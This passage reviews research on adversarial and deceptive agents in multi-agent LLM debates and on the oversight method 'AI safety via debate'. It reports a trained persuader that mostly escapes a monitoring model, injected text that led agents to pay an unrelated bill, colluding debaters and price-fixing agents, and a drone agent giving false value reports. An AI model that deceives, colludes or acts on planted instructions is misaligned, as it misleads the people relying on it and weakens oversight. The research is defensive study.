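The adversary also has a vote, which lowers the group's accuracy even before anyone argues. When one of three votes is always wrong, the majority is right only if both honest agents are right. If each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently, that happens 64% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a majority vote among three honest agents.

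The same calculation predicts that GPT-3.5's first vote on TruthfulQA would be right about 31% of the time, but it was right 47.2% of the time. Copies of a model tend to be right on the same questions, so the two honest agents outvoted the adversary more often than independent agents would have. Accuracy then fell further, to 21.6%, during the discussion.

GPT-4o resisted much better, but its adversary was also less consistent in giving wrong answers. On MMLU, the adversary answered 33% of the questions correctly in the first round, despite its instructions, and 16% in the third. Part of the fall in agreement and in the vote's accuracy therefore reflects the adversary following its instructions more closely. The honest agents' accuracy is the safer measure of resistance, and it barely changed.

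Longer debates did not help the honest agents recover. Adding agents made the vote more accurate, but its accuracy still fell from round to round. Warning the agents that someone might be trying to mislead them helped with most models but not all.

### A trained persuader

GPT-4o's results are limited evidence that better models solve the problem, because its adversary had only been told to persuade, not trained to. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to argue for wrong answers against three honest agents running the larger Qwen3.5-9B. The honest agents' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 68.9% to 25.4%. The strongest earlier attack the researchers tested lowered it to 42.8%.

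The trained agent was also hard to spot. A monitoring model that read the transcripts identified it in 13.0% of debates. In debates with no dishonest agent, the same monitor flagged an agent as dishonest 20.5% of the time.

### What a different model adds, and what it can cost

Agents running different models may correct each other's mistakes, but one of them could be dishonest. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, measured both effects in debates among three agents. The agents first answered independently, then discussed their answers for four rounds. Starting with three agents running the same model, the researchers replaced one with an agent running a different model, which was honest in some debates and argued for a wrong answer in others. The table gives the accuracy of the honest agents running the original model.

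| Original model and test | Third participant | First answers | After one exchange | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard maths | Another copy | 44.3% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| | Honest gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 69.8% | 71.1% |
| | Dishonest gpt-oss-120b | 43.7% | 34.2% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1, hard maths | Another copy | 75.8% | 75.6% | 74.8% |
| | Honest gpt-oss-120b | 75.9% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
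| | Dishonest gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B, school maths | Another copy | 41.8% | 40.8% | 40.1% |
| | Honest Gemma 2B | 42.5% | 46.1% | 43.7% |
| | Dishonest Gemma 2B | 42.2% | 36.2% | 33.2% |

An honest newcomer helped in all three cases, though not necessarily because it was a different kind of model. The large Llama agents could hardly have gained 27 points unless gpt-oss solved many problems they couldn't. A stronger Llama model might have helped them just as much.

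Suppose the newcomer is dishonest with probability q. If an honest one raises accuracy by G and a dishonest one lowers it by L, inviting it pays on average when (1 − q)G is greater than qL, or

q < G / (G + L).

Nilayam and colleagues calculate this threshold from the share of answer changes that end in a wrong answer. For the large Llama agents, that share was 89.1% with another copy, 35.2% with an honest newcomer and 90.0% with a dishonest one. G, the gain from an honest newcomer, is therefore 53.9 points, and L, the loss from a dishonest one, is 0.9 points. The newcomer would be worth inviting unless it was more than 98.4% likely to be dishonest.

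That threshold is far too generous. The dishonest newcomer barely altered the share of changes that were to a wrong answer, but it made the agents change their answers more than three times as often. So changes to a wrong answer rose from 11.0% of all opportunities to 39.8%.

With the final accuracies in the table instead, the threshold falls to 59% for the large Llama agents and from Nilayam and colleagues' 76.5% to 34% for the small ones, but rises from 87.6% to 96% for GPT-4.1. A firm with weak agents therefore has much more reason to be careful about which agents it lets into the discussion.

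### When the dishonest agent is already there

Nilayam and colleagues also took groups of three identical agents, one of them dishonest, and replaced one of the two honest agents with an honest gpt-oss. For the problems that every honest agent first got right, they counted how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong.

| Model and test | No dishonest agent | One dishonest copy | Dishonest copy plus honest gpt-oss |
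|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard maths | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard maths | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science problems | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

All three groups improved, although the science group still lost more right answers than it did without a dishonest agent. The last column counts gpt-oss among the honest agents, so some of the improvement may come from replacing an agent that easily abandons right answers with one that doesn't, rather than from better protection for the agent that stayed.

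The GPT-4.1 groups finished the hard maths problems with the same number of right answers whether or not one copy was dishonest, but they got different problems right. The dishonest agent kept some honest agents on a wrong answer but also discouraged others from changing a right one.

Nilayam and colleagues then varied how well the dishonest copy argued, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, and found no consistent effect. They suggest that having a participant committed to a wrong answer matters more than the arguments it makes. But they ran this test with GPT-4.1 on hard maths, where the dishonest copy had almost no overall effect, so there was little for better arguments to change. The trained persuader's success on MMLU-Pro suggests that arguments matter when an answer is harder for agents to check.

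### Persuading the agents or the one that decides

In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' *MADBench* (2026), an orchestrator sends a question to five agents. The agents normally have one exchange, then the orchestrator reads their answers and decides. The benchmark's 3,958 test cases cover six threats: malicious instructions in the task, instructions in a file or email, false documents in an agent's reference library, altered descriptions of tools, dishonest agents, and a corrupted orchestrator.

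For accuracy, the attack success rate is the share of questions that the system gets wrong under attack, out of those it answers correctly without one. Liu and colleagues also count runs in which the system reads or changes something it shouldn't, and measure the extra tokens used. For the first four threats, the amplification factor is the result for debate divided by the result for a single agent. A factor below 1 means debate reduced the damage.

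When attackers tried to make the system give wrong answers to factual questions, they succeeded 0.74 times as often against debate as against a single agent when they used false documents, and 0.87 times as often when they altered tool descriptions. Debate did worse when agents had to act. When attackers planted instructions in files or emails, unauthorised actions were 1.2 to 3 times as common with debate as with a single agent, depending on the attacker's aim.

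Part of that increase is expected, because five agents have five chances to open a forbidden file. But discussion can add to the problem. In one task, the principal asked only for a change of address, and planted text led the agents to an unrelated bill. An agent working alone read the bill but only changed the address. In the debate, two of the five agents at first wanted to pay the bill, and after one exchange all five wanted to. The orchestrator then paid it.

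Dishonest agents were more effective when they coordinated. When three of the five agents pushed the same wrong answer, the attack success rate was 28.3%, compared with 11.3% for three dishonest agents without a shared answer. The rate was 14.8% with one dishonest agent and 17.0% with two pushing the same wrong answer. These percentages are uncertain because they represent only 15, 6, 8 and 9 successful attacks, each out of about 53 questions.

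At most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one, so most of the damage happened when the orchestrator decided. In a question about the highest-grossing film, two honest agents began with the right answer but became unsure, and the orchestrator sided with the three dishonest agents because they were the majority. In a question about a Nobel prize, it overruled three agents misled by false documents because the other two had better evidence.

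With three agents colluding, the attack success rate fell from 28.3% with GPT-4o to 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. But the dishonest agents also ran on the newer models, and may have argued less wholeheartedly for falsehoods, as GPT-4o's adversary did in 2024. Better debaters cannot make up for a corrupted orchestrator, which made the system give the wrong answer every time.

### Limiting how far agents can be moved

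Liu and colleagues did not test any dedicated defences, so the evidence on those comes from other work. One option is to give weight to the agents' first answers, which assumes that agents are often right before they debate. *Free-MAD* (2025) does this by basing the decision on answers from every round instead of only the last. In Amayuelas and colleagues' debates, GPT-3.5's first vote on TruthfulQA was more than twice as accurate as its last. But relying on first answers alone would have kept the large Llama agents at 43.8%, when an honest newcomer could raise them to 71.1%. Both comparisons come from ordinary debates, not tests of *Free-MAD*'s rule.

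Limiting the number of rounds makes sense if honest corrections work faster than dishonest persuasion, and Nilayam and colleagues' results support this. After one exchange, the large Llama agents had made nearly all of their gain from an honest newcomer but had suffered less than half of the loss from a dishonest one. With either newcomer, the small Llama agents did better after one exchange than at the end. One exchange therefore looks like a sensible default for problems like these. In *MADBench*, where few honest agents changed their minds, the attack success rate showed no clear trend between one and three rounds.

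Ju and colleagues instead trained the honest agents to give the same answers under attack as they gave without one. Accuracy under attack rose from 25.4% to 68.8%, and the training also protected the agents against the strongest earlier persuader. Accuracy without an attack rose slightly, from 68.9% to 71.3%, so the training did not make the agents too stubborn to debate well. The defence assumes that future persuaders will argue in similar ways. Ju and colleagues did not retrain their persuader against the retrained agents, so an adapted one might do better.

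With three methods that filter messages, accuracy under attack reached only 32% to 46%. Filtering can also hurt honest agents. In a separate game where agents had to agree on a number, one filter cut their success rate from 45.8% to 25.1% with no dishonest agent present.

### Deciding whom to believe

The firm could give more weight to agents that have been right before. This assumes that agents keep the same identity and that their past behaviour predicts what they will do next. A dishonest agent can exploit this by answering honestly until it has a good reputation. If three trusted agents each have a weight of 5 and seven others each have a weight of 2, the three outvote the seven by 15 to 14.

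*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines an agent's record with a small model's check of its current answer. It also caps the combined weight of agents that run on the same model, which requires knowing which model each agent uses. In tests with ten agents, three of them dishonest, *MiniRep* averaged 61.95% on competition maths under attack, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative. It was barely ahead on programming, and results were mixed on labelling emotions.

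On maths, *MiniRep* was 7.5 points ahead when no agent was dishonest, almost the same as its lead under attack. It seems to be better at picking good answers in general, but not clearly better at resisting dishonest agents. Zhang and colleagues also used recorded answers with no discussion, so their test doesn't show what happens when a trusted agent persuades the others.

Requiring agents to give evidence that others can check avoids relying on reputation, but it only works if someone checks the evidence. The large Llama agents could have reworked the maths problems, yet a dishonest participant still halved their accuracy. *MADBench* requires agents to report the evidence they found, and its orchestrator sometimes used this evidence to reject a false majority, as in the Nobel prize question. In the film question, it went with the majority instead. These two cases don't show how much the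 requirement helps in general.

A dishonest agent can also invent its evidence. In *MADBench*, agents report what their tools returned, but the other agents do not automatically see the original output. The firm could have its software attach that output to each report. The agent working for the supplier could still choose which laptop tests to run, but it could not change their results.

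## Whether the true side wins a debate before a judge

Instead of asking its agents to agree, the firm could also have two of them argue for different laptops and let the purchasing manager decide. A dishonest agent would then have no vote, and it would face an opponent with a reason to expose it. But the manager knows less than either agent, so the result depends on whether the true case is easier to defend in front of her.

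### A contest with one winner

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this arrangement as a way to train AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. Most of the systems that Motger and colleagues reviewed settle a debate by vote, but here the debaters do not vote.

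The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, an agent's best way to win is to tell the truth, because its opponent will expose a lie. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement might change the judge's mind, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change it again.

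If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska. The rule against switching answers keeps debates short, since the agents follow only one of many possible lines of argument.

### From a thousand repairs to one

Suppose Alice argues for a laptop by claiming that 40 of the 1,024 sold last year needed repairs. The true number is 60. Both agents have read all the repair records, but the manager has time to read only one.

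The manager asks Alice to divide her 40 repairs between the first 512 laptops and the rest, and Alice answers 15 and 25. The true numbers for the two halves add up to 60, so at least one of Alice's numbers must be too low. Bob points to a half where her number is too low, and Alice has to divide that number between the two halves of that group. After ten divisions, only one laptop is left. Alice has to maintain that it never needed repairs, but the manager opens its record and finds that it did.

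The manager has checked ten sums and read one record. If Alice had given the true number at every stage, Bob would have had no false half to point to. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the primes in a very large range.

"AI Safety via Debate" generalises the argument with a result from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory different problems require. The paper replaces the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If one agent gives H an answer with supporting evidence, H can also settle questions whose answers are quick to check.

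A debate extends this further. Alice can win on question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Alice has an opening statement x₀ that lets her answer whatever Bob replies, turn after turn, until H decides in her favour. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

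The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much calculation that takes, and that the judge never gets the final check wrong. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real systems to handle all of PSPACE. A human judge may cling to an existing belief or lose track of a long argument. Some questions also depend on weighing many pieces of weak evidence, which is harder to reduce to one false step. It is useful to ask for the judge's opinion after each statement. If it is still swinging back and forth at the end, the debate has not settled the question.

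Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified 59.4% of digits correctly. When an honest agent and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. Without that requirement, the honest agent won only 74.4%. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not alter them, so the judge always had some reliable evidence.

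### When nobody can find the error

In the repair example, Bob knew which half of Alice's claim was false. Suppose instead that only one of her 1,024 entries is wrong. Bob knows from the repair centre's bill that her total is one too low, but neither agent can tell which entry is wrong without taking the laptops apart. Bob has to guess which half contains the error at each division, so his chance of reaching the false entry is 1 in 1,024, and he will almost certainly lose the debate even though he is right about the total.

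A debater can sometimes split a false claim into many smaller claims so that neither side can find the false one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. When a number is the product of two very large primes, a fast test can show that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. Both debaters know that her claim about at least one range is false, but neither can tell which.

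The problem also arises outside mathematics. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that in debates between people about physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a serious error that was very hard to locate.

The judge can't solve this by believing Bob when he says there must be an error somewhere. Honest arguments can be long too, and a dishonest Bob could then defeat them by making the same claim. But if the judge rejects such claims, Alice can win with false arguments.

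In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), three of the same researchers had found a way around the problem. In their version of debate, the side with the correct answer has a higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. For a computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works, which would lose much of what made debate attractive.

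### Betting on doubts

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer method, Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, expresses his doubt by stating how likely each subclaim is to be true and how their errors are correlated. Alice then picks one subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down, and the process repeats until the human judge can check what is left.

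If Bob gives a subclaim probability p, Alice's bet pays

s(z − p),

where s is 1 if she says p is too low and −1 if she says it is too high, and z is 1 if the subclaim turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the final round, z comes from the judge. In earlier rounds, it comes from Bob's own next set of estimates, so Alice can also profit by catching him being inconsistent.

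Suppose Alice's argument needs all 12 of its subclaims to be true, but exactly one is false and neither agent knows which. Bob can say that the conclusion is false and that each subclaim has an 11 in 12 chance of being true. If Alice bets that a subclaim is true, she gains 1/12 in eleven cases out of twelve and loses 11/12 in the other. Her average gain is zero, so Bob no longer has to find the error to stop her from profiting.

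A dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all 12 subclaims are true. Alice would then win every bet, but only 1/12 each time, so Bob would lose little by denying a true conclusion. With more subclaims, he would lose even less.

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an honest argument to be stable. If each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's probability of being wrong must be at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. When a conclusion depends on all 12 subclaims, ρ is 12.

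Suppose that 8 of 12 studies found that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies support it. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong for her claim to be false. To deny it, Bob has to give those eight an average probability of at least 25% of being wrong, so ρ is 4. If the studies are sound and Alice knows it, she can find a bet that pays at least 1/4.

Bob's error can shrink by a factor of ρ each time the argument branches, so the stakes rise by the same factor each round. If he keeps lying, Alice's eventual win outweighs her earlier losses.

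With d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice who has a stable argument can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. Against a suitable Bob, no strategy earns her more than

P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is an error that Bob can make smaller by using more computing power. Apart from that error, she cannot reach the honest payoff unless she answers correctly.

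### What the new guarantee still assumes

The protection against false arguments does not depend on stability. But if Alice has only an unstable argument for a true answer, the method rejects that argument because it can't distinguish it from a false one. This could exclude many mathematical proofs, in which one bad step ruins the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use betting only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

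The guarantee also requires an honest Alice to know the answer to every subclaim she might face. It doesn't cover her if she reached the right conclusion through experience or intuition and can't break it into parts she can answer.

Bob can need a lot of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe his computing needs as comparable to Alice's, but their bound includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. Each extra subclaim multiplies that factor by eight, so going from 5 subclaims to 12 multiplies it by about two million. The guarantee is therefore practical only if Alice breaks her argument into a few parts at a time.

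The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him can't be run in practice because each step needs the true answers. Ordinary training would have to find a similar strategy some other way. The guarantee also covers only average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still get individual questions wrong. And if people make systematic mistakes when they check the final claims, the debaters may learn to exploit them.

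The first version, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem caused by its definition of stability, which used probabilities that depended on the other subclaims. The July 2026 revision corrects this by considering separately how likely each subclaim is to be wrong. The theory now gives a clearer account of when debate should work, but it comes with recommendations for experiments, not a trained system.

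### How much debate helped judges

The best-known experiments used simpler debates. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two AI debaters a science-fiction story and a difficult question about it. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge could not see the story and chose an answer after reading up to 900 words of argument from three rounds of debate.

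For comparison, some judges decided without help and others questioned a single AI "consultant", which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The debaters and consultants ran on GPT-4-Turbo and used the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument.

| What the judge had | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 48% | 60% |
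| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 89% or more |

The last human figure comes from an earlier study by other researchers. Debate brought human judges close to the accuracy of people who had read the story, while AI judges remained much less accurate.

Software also marked each quotation that matched the story word for word, and judges were told to trust only those. Like the agents that chose pixels in 2018, debaters could select evidence but could not pass off fake evidence as genuine. The consultants had the same tool, so it can't explain why debate did better than consultancy. It may explain part of the gain over judges who had no help, and a debate about something the judge can't check might go worse.

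Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer in half the cases. A judge who always believed it would be right only 50% of the time. A real adviser would normally recommend the answer it thinks is right. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story, so a judge who accepted its honest answer would beat the 76% from debate.

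If a dishonest adviser always misleads the judge, accepting the adviser's answer works better than debate only when the adviser is more than about 82% likely to be honest (75.6/92.5). A firm with good reason to trust its agent might therefore do better to ask it directly than to hold a debate.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, using weaker language models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. The advantage is therefore not limited to reading stories, but the same objection to the baseline applies.

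Debate helps a judge less when the judge already has the evidence. In Mao and colleagues' safety cases, for example, reading the sources alone was enough. But their debaters did not compete for a reward, so those cases do not directly test Irving and colleagues' proposal.

### Whether persuasive debaters are dangerous

Training agents to be convincing may also train them to deceive. Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that AI systems out-persuade expert humans, which makes this worry more pressing for a human judge. In a debate, both sides are AI systems, so the risk depends on whether their persuasive skill helps the true side more than the false one.

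Khan and colleagues tested this by running a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different methods for improving arguments. They gave each debater separate ratings for arguing the right and wrong answers, using the Elo scale from chess. Debaters did better when they had the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. More persuasive debaters also made the judge more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

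The Elo formula shows what equal skill does. If arguing for the truth is worth a points, and the honest debater is s points more skilled than the liar, the honest debater wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(a + s)/400)).

When the debaters are equally skilled, s is zero. If the truth's advantage, a, is 200 points, the honest debater then has a 76% chance of winning, which is about the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' AI judges. Making both debaters more persuasive by the same amount changes that chance only if it also changes a, and on the story questions it raised a.

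If the liar is 200 points more skilled, the honest debater's chance of winning falls to 50%, and at 400 points it falls to 24%. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding is therefore a serious concern when a person has to argue against an AI system, or when one supplier has a much better agent than the other. It is less of a concern when the debaters are equally skilled, provided that a is positive. If the judge responds mainly to confidence or charm, a could be zero or negative, and the honest debater would have no advantage over an equally skilled liar.

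### Two debaters that act as one

Irving and colleagues suggest running both debaters on the same model to keep them equally strong. But copies of a model also tend to make the same choices, which could weaken the guarantee that the true side wins, because that guarantee depends on each debater having a reason to expose the other.

Opposed payoffs give each debater a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and two equal debaters, Alice and Bob, each win half the time. If Alice notices a flaw in Bob's case, exposing it wins her the debate. Bob can't offer her a deal to keep quiet that benefits them both, because their payoffs always add up to 1. Even if they took turns hiding each other's mistakes, they would still average 0.5 each, the same as if they competed.

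Opposed payoffs may make debaters too eager to win, so a designer might add a bonus, b, for each debater when the judge believes both were honest. Alice then gets 0.5 + b for hiding Bob's flaw and 1 for exposing it, so in a single debate she keeps quiet if b is more than 0.5.

If they meet repeatedly, a much smaller bonus can be enough, just as repeated sales can keep laptop prices high. Suppose that once either debater exposes the other, they expose each other from then on and average 0.5 per debate. By the same reasoning as for the sellers, silence can last if

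δ ≥ 1 − 2b,

where δ is again the discount factor. With a bonus of 0.1, δ has to be at least 0.8. Without a bonus it would have to be 1, which means that no impatience at all, however slight, is compatible with a pact. Irving and colleagues make a similar point when they note that playing a zero-sum game repeatedly does not change the best way to play it.

This reasoning assumes that the debaters pursue the payoffs their designers gave them. Agents may have learned other habits, such as helping their peers at the expense of their own attempts, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident. Two debaters with this habit might protect each other even when neither gains.

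Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, regard a group as a collective agent when treating it as one agent with one goal successfully predicts its behavior, including how it responds to changes. Individual members don't have to hold that goal or communicate about it.

In one simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on pollution levels. Treating each country as a single agent cut the prediction error by 88.6% when the median vote decided the level. When one randomly chosen citizen decided, the same approach made predictions 9.3% worse than a simple baseline. The citizens were the same in both cases, so how well a group resembles one agent can depend on the rules that connect its members.

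Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying this to debate but did not test any debaters. They warn that the safety guarantee could break down if two debaters formed a collective agent with a goal other than truthful argument. They also prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group cannot form a collective agent if its members' strategies stay the same whatever happens in the rest of the system. This proof doesn't rule out a collective agent formed by debaters in training, because they adapt their strategies to the rewards and to each other.

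A judge facing two colluding debaters is in much the same position as one facing a dishonest consultant, except that the presence of a second debater makes it look as though someone has checked the argument. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive consultants did more harm, so we expect more skilled colluding debaters to be more dangerous too.

The firm could test for this by planting a serious error in one agent's case and seeing whether the other exposes it. If the same model reliably finds such errors when reviewing the case alone but misses them in debates, the manager should stop relying on the debaters to check each other. Passing would be weaker evidence, since debaters could expose planted errors and still keep quiet about their own.

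## How incentives turn one pattern into another

Agents told to cooperate, compete or debate may follow a different pattern. Sellers' agents that are supposed to compete can keep prices high together, and purchasing agents that are supposed to check each other's work can approve it without reading it. The agents' instructions set the assigned pattern, but the actual pattern of behavior also depends on the rewards, how scarce they are and what the agents expect of each other.

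### How one bonus starts a contest

Suppose two of the firm's agents check laptop models for faults, and each has notes that would help the other. An agent checks 6 models with its partner's notes and 4 without them. Sharing its own notes doesn't reduce the number it checks. The firm gives each agent points equal to half the pair's total. Later it adds a 4-point bonus for the agent that checks more models, split evenly if they tie.

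| What the agents do | Models checked | Points without the bonus | Points with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 8 and 8 |
| The first shares, the second withholds | 4 and 6 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 9 |
| Both withhold | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 6 and 6 |

Whatever its partner does, an agent that shares gains a point if there is no bonus and loses a point if there is one. If both agents maximize their own points under the bonus, the firm still awards 12 points but gets 8 models checked instead of 12.

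An agent that shares gains one point from its half of the total but loses half of the bonus, so sharing leaves it worse off whenever the bonus is above 2 points. A firm could create such a bonus by accident, for example by keeping only its best-performing agent for the next job.

The firm could also give each agent points only for the models it checks itself. Sharing would then not affect an agent's own points, so its only reason to share would be the instruction to cooperate.

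### Competitors that start to cooperate

In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) looked for the opposite change. They put agents, mostly running GPT-4, into three contests without telling them to cooperate, and avoided hints such as the phrase "price war".

In one contest, two firms set prices in a market where the competitive price was 6 and a price of 8 would have maximised their joint profit. Firms that could not talk settled at about 7 by round 400, while those that could talk made explicit price agreements within the first 30 rounds and ended up near 8. When the researchers cut off the conversation after 400 rounds, prices settled between 7 and 8, so talking seems to have helped keep prices near 8.

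In another contest, 24 agents each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average won a dollar. The agents' choices became more alike with more rounds of discussion. Wu and colleagues count this as cooperation because agents that choose the same number can win together. An agreement to choose the same number is easy to exploit. If all 24 choose 33, they tie, but an agent that switches to 22 wins alone, because two-thirds of the new average is about 21.7. An agent that keeps to the agreed number may therefore be giving up a chance to win alone. But similar choices are weak evidence of cooperation, since agents that read each other's reasoning could converge while each is still trying to win.

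In the third contest, 100 agents evacuated a room through three exits. After 30 rounds, an average of 92.2 had escaped when they could talk, compared with 88.4 when they could not. The agents that could talk had been slightly behind at round 15, and nearly all agents were out by round 50 in both versions. The benefit is small, and it is uncertain because each version was run only five times. Wu and colleagues describe the whole study as a proof of concept.

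Later studies used different games, so they don't directly replicate these results, but some of their findings are consistent with them. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate when their instructions covered several rounds and one agent's gain was not simply another's loss. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

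*CoopEval* (2026) found much less cooperation in games that had nothing to support it, such as repeated play or reputations. In those games, reasoning models failed to cooperate, and so did some models without extended reasoning. When more successful agents gradually replaced less successful ones, cooperative agents such as those running GPT-4o died out and everyone's payoffs fell. Competitors therefore don't reliably become cooperative by themselves, and seem to need a future in which cooperating can benefit them.

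Agents may also cooperate because they expect their partner to think as they do. In the case of the laptop checkers with the bonus, an agent that believes there is a probability p that its partner will make the same choice expects 8p + 5(1 − p) points from sharing and 6p + 9(1 − p) from withholding. Sharing looks better if p is more than two-thirds.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested this kind of reasoning by telling agents how similar they were to each other. Models' responses differed drastically. Agents that had to judge similarity from another model's reasoning consistently rated that reasoning as very similar to their own. An agent that overestimates p this way might share with a partner that then withholds.

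### Cooperators that start to compete

Huang and colleagues tested three ways in which agents with a common task can start to look after themselves.

In the first test, three agents had five rounds to divide up a project's three steps, one each. They knew that the project would fail if any step remained unclaimed. In the most unequal version, one step was worth 5 points and the other two were worth 1 point each, though every step took the same amount of time. All three runs failed because agents put off the 1-point steps in the hope that others would take them. If an agent can take a certain 1 point now, it still makes sense to hold out for the 5-point step when it thinks it has more than a 20% chance of getting it. The agents also had instructions to be energetic and reward-seeking, which probably made them hold out longer.

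The second test involved two drones exploring a grid. Each round, a coordinator chose four cells and told only the first drone what they were worth. The first drone reported the values to the second, which chose a cell, and then the first drone chose from the rest. Both drones had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. The first drone gave false values in 72 of 128 reports, including at least one in each of the eight runs.

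In the opening round of one run, the cells were worth 2, 1, 0 and −1. The first drone reported the 2 as a 0 and the 1 as a 2. The second drone then took the cell worth 1, leaving the 2 for the first. The team still scored the maximum of 3, so the lie only moved a point from the second drone to the first. The first drone had arguably followed its instructions, which ranked the two goals but did not ask for honest reports.

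False reports can still endanger the team. Later in the same run, the first drone reported a hazard worth −1 as worth 1, and the team avoided a loss only because the second drone went elsewhere. That report had no obvious benefit for the first drone, so some of the 72 false reports may have been mistakes. A version of the experiment without the private goal would have helped separate mistakes from strategy.

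The third test took place in a simulated warehouse, where one agent picked items from shelves and a faster agent packed them. An agent gained 10 points for each operation it completed and lost 0.1 for each second it was idle. The packer often had nothing to pack. It started picking items itself in nine of ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash but never did with GPT-4o-mini, and in one GPT-4o-mini run its score fell to −18.8 while it waited.

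Only one agent could pick at a time, so the packer was competing with its partner for work. But Huang and colleagues counted only departures from the assigned role and did not measure whether the warehouse shipped fewer items. A manager might welcome a packer that helps out. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents might keep to their roles if they were not penalized for idling, but they did not test this.

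Agents can start to compete even when they have nothing to gain from it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave tasks to ten copies of a model. Each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. The researchers told the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. Each agent earned revenue only from its own tasks, as in the version of the laptop example where sharing doesn't affect an agent's points. Sending information was free, and the sender kept its copy.

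Agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a program that always asked for what it needed and shared what it had. Agents running OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many. In their private notes, the o3 agents described information as a "bargaining chip" and planned to wait for replies before sending anything, even though the group had no market for trading it.

A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum. A small reward can therefore move agents back towards cooperation as well as turn them against each other. These models date from 2025, and the differences between them suggest that a newer model could behave quite differently.

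### A debate with a threat of elimination

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) varied the incentives in a debate between AI agents. The main group was Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. In one version, the agents discussed a task. In another, the agents were also told that only one of them could win and that the loser would get nothing and disappear from the platform.

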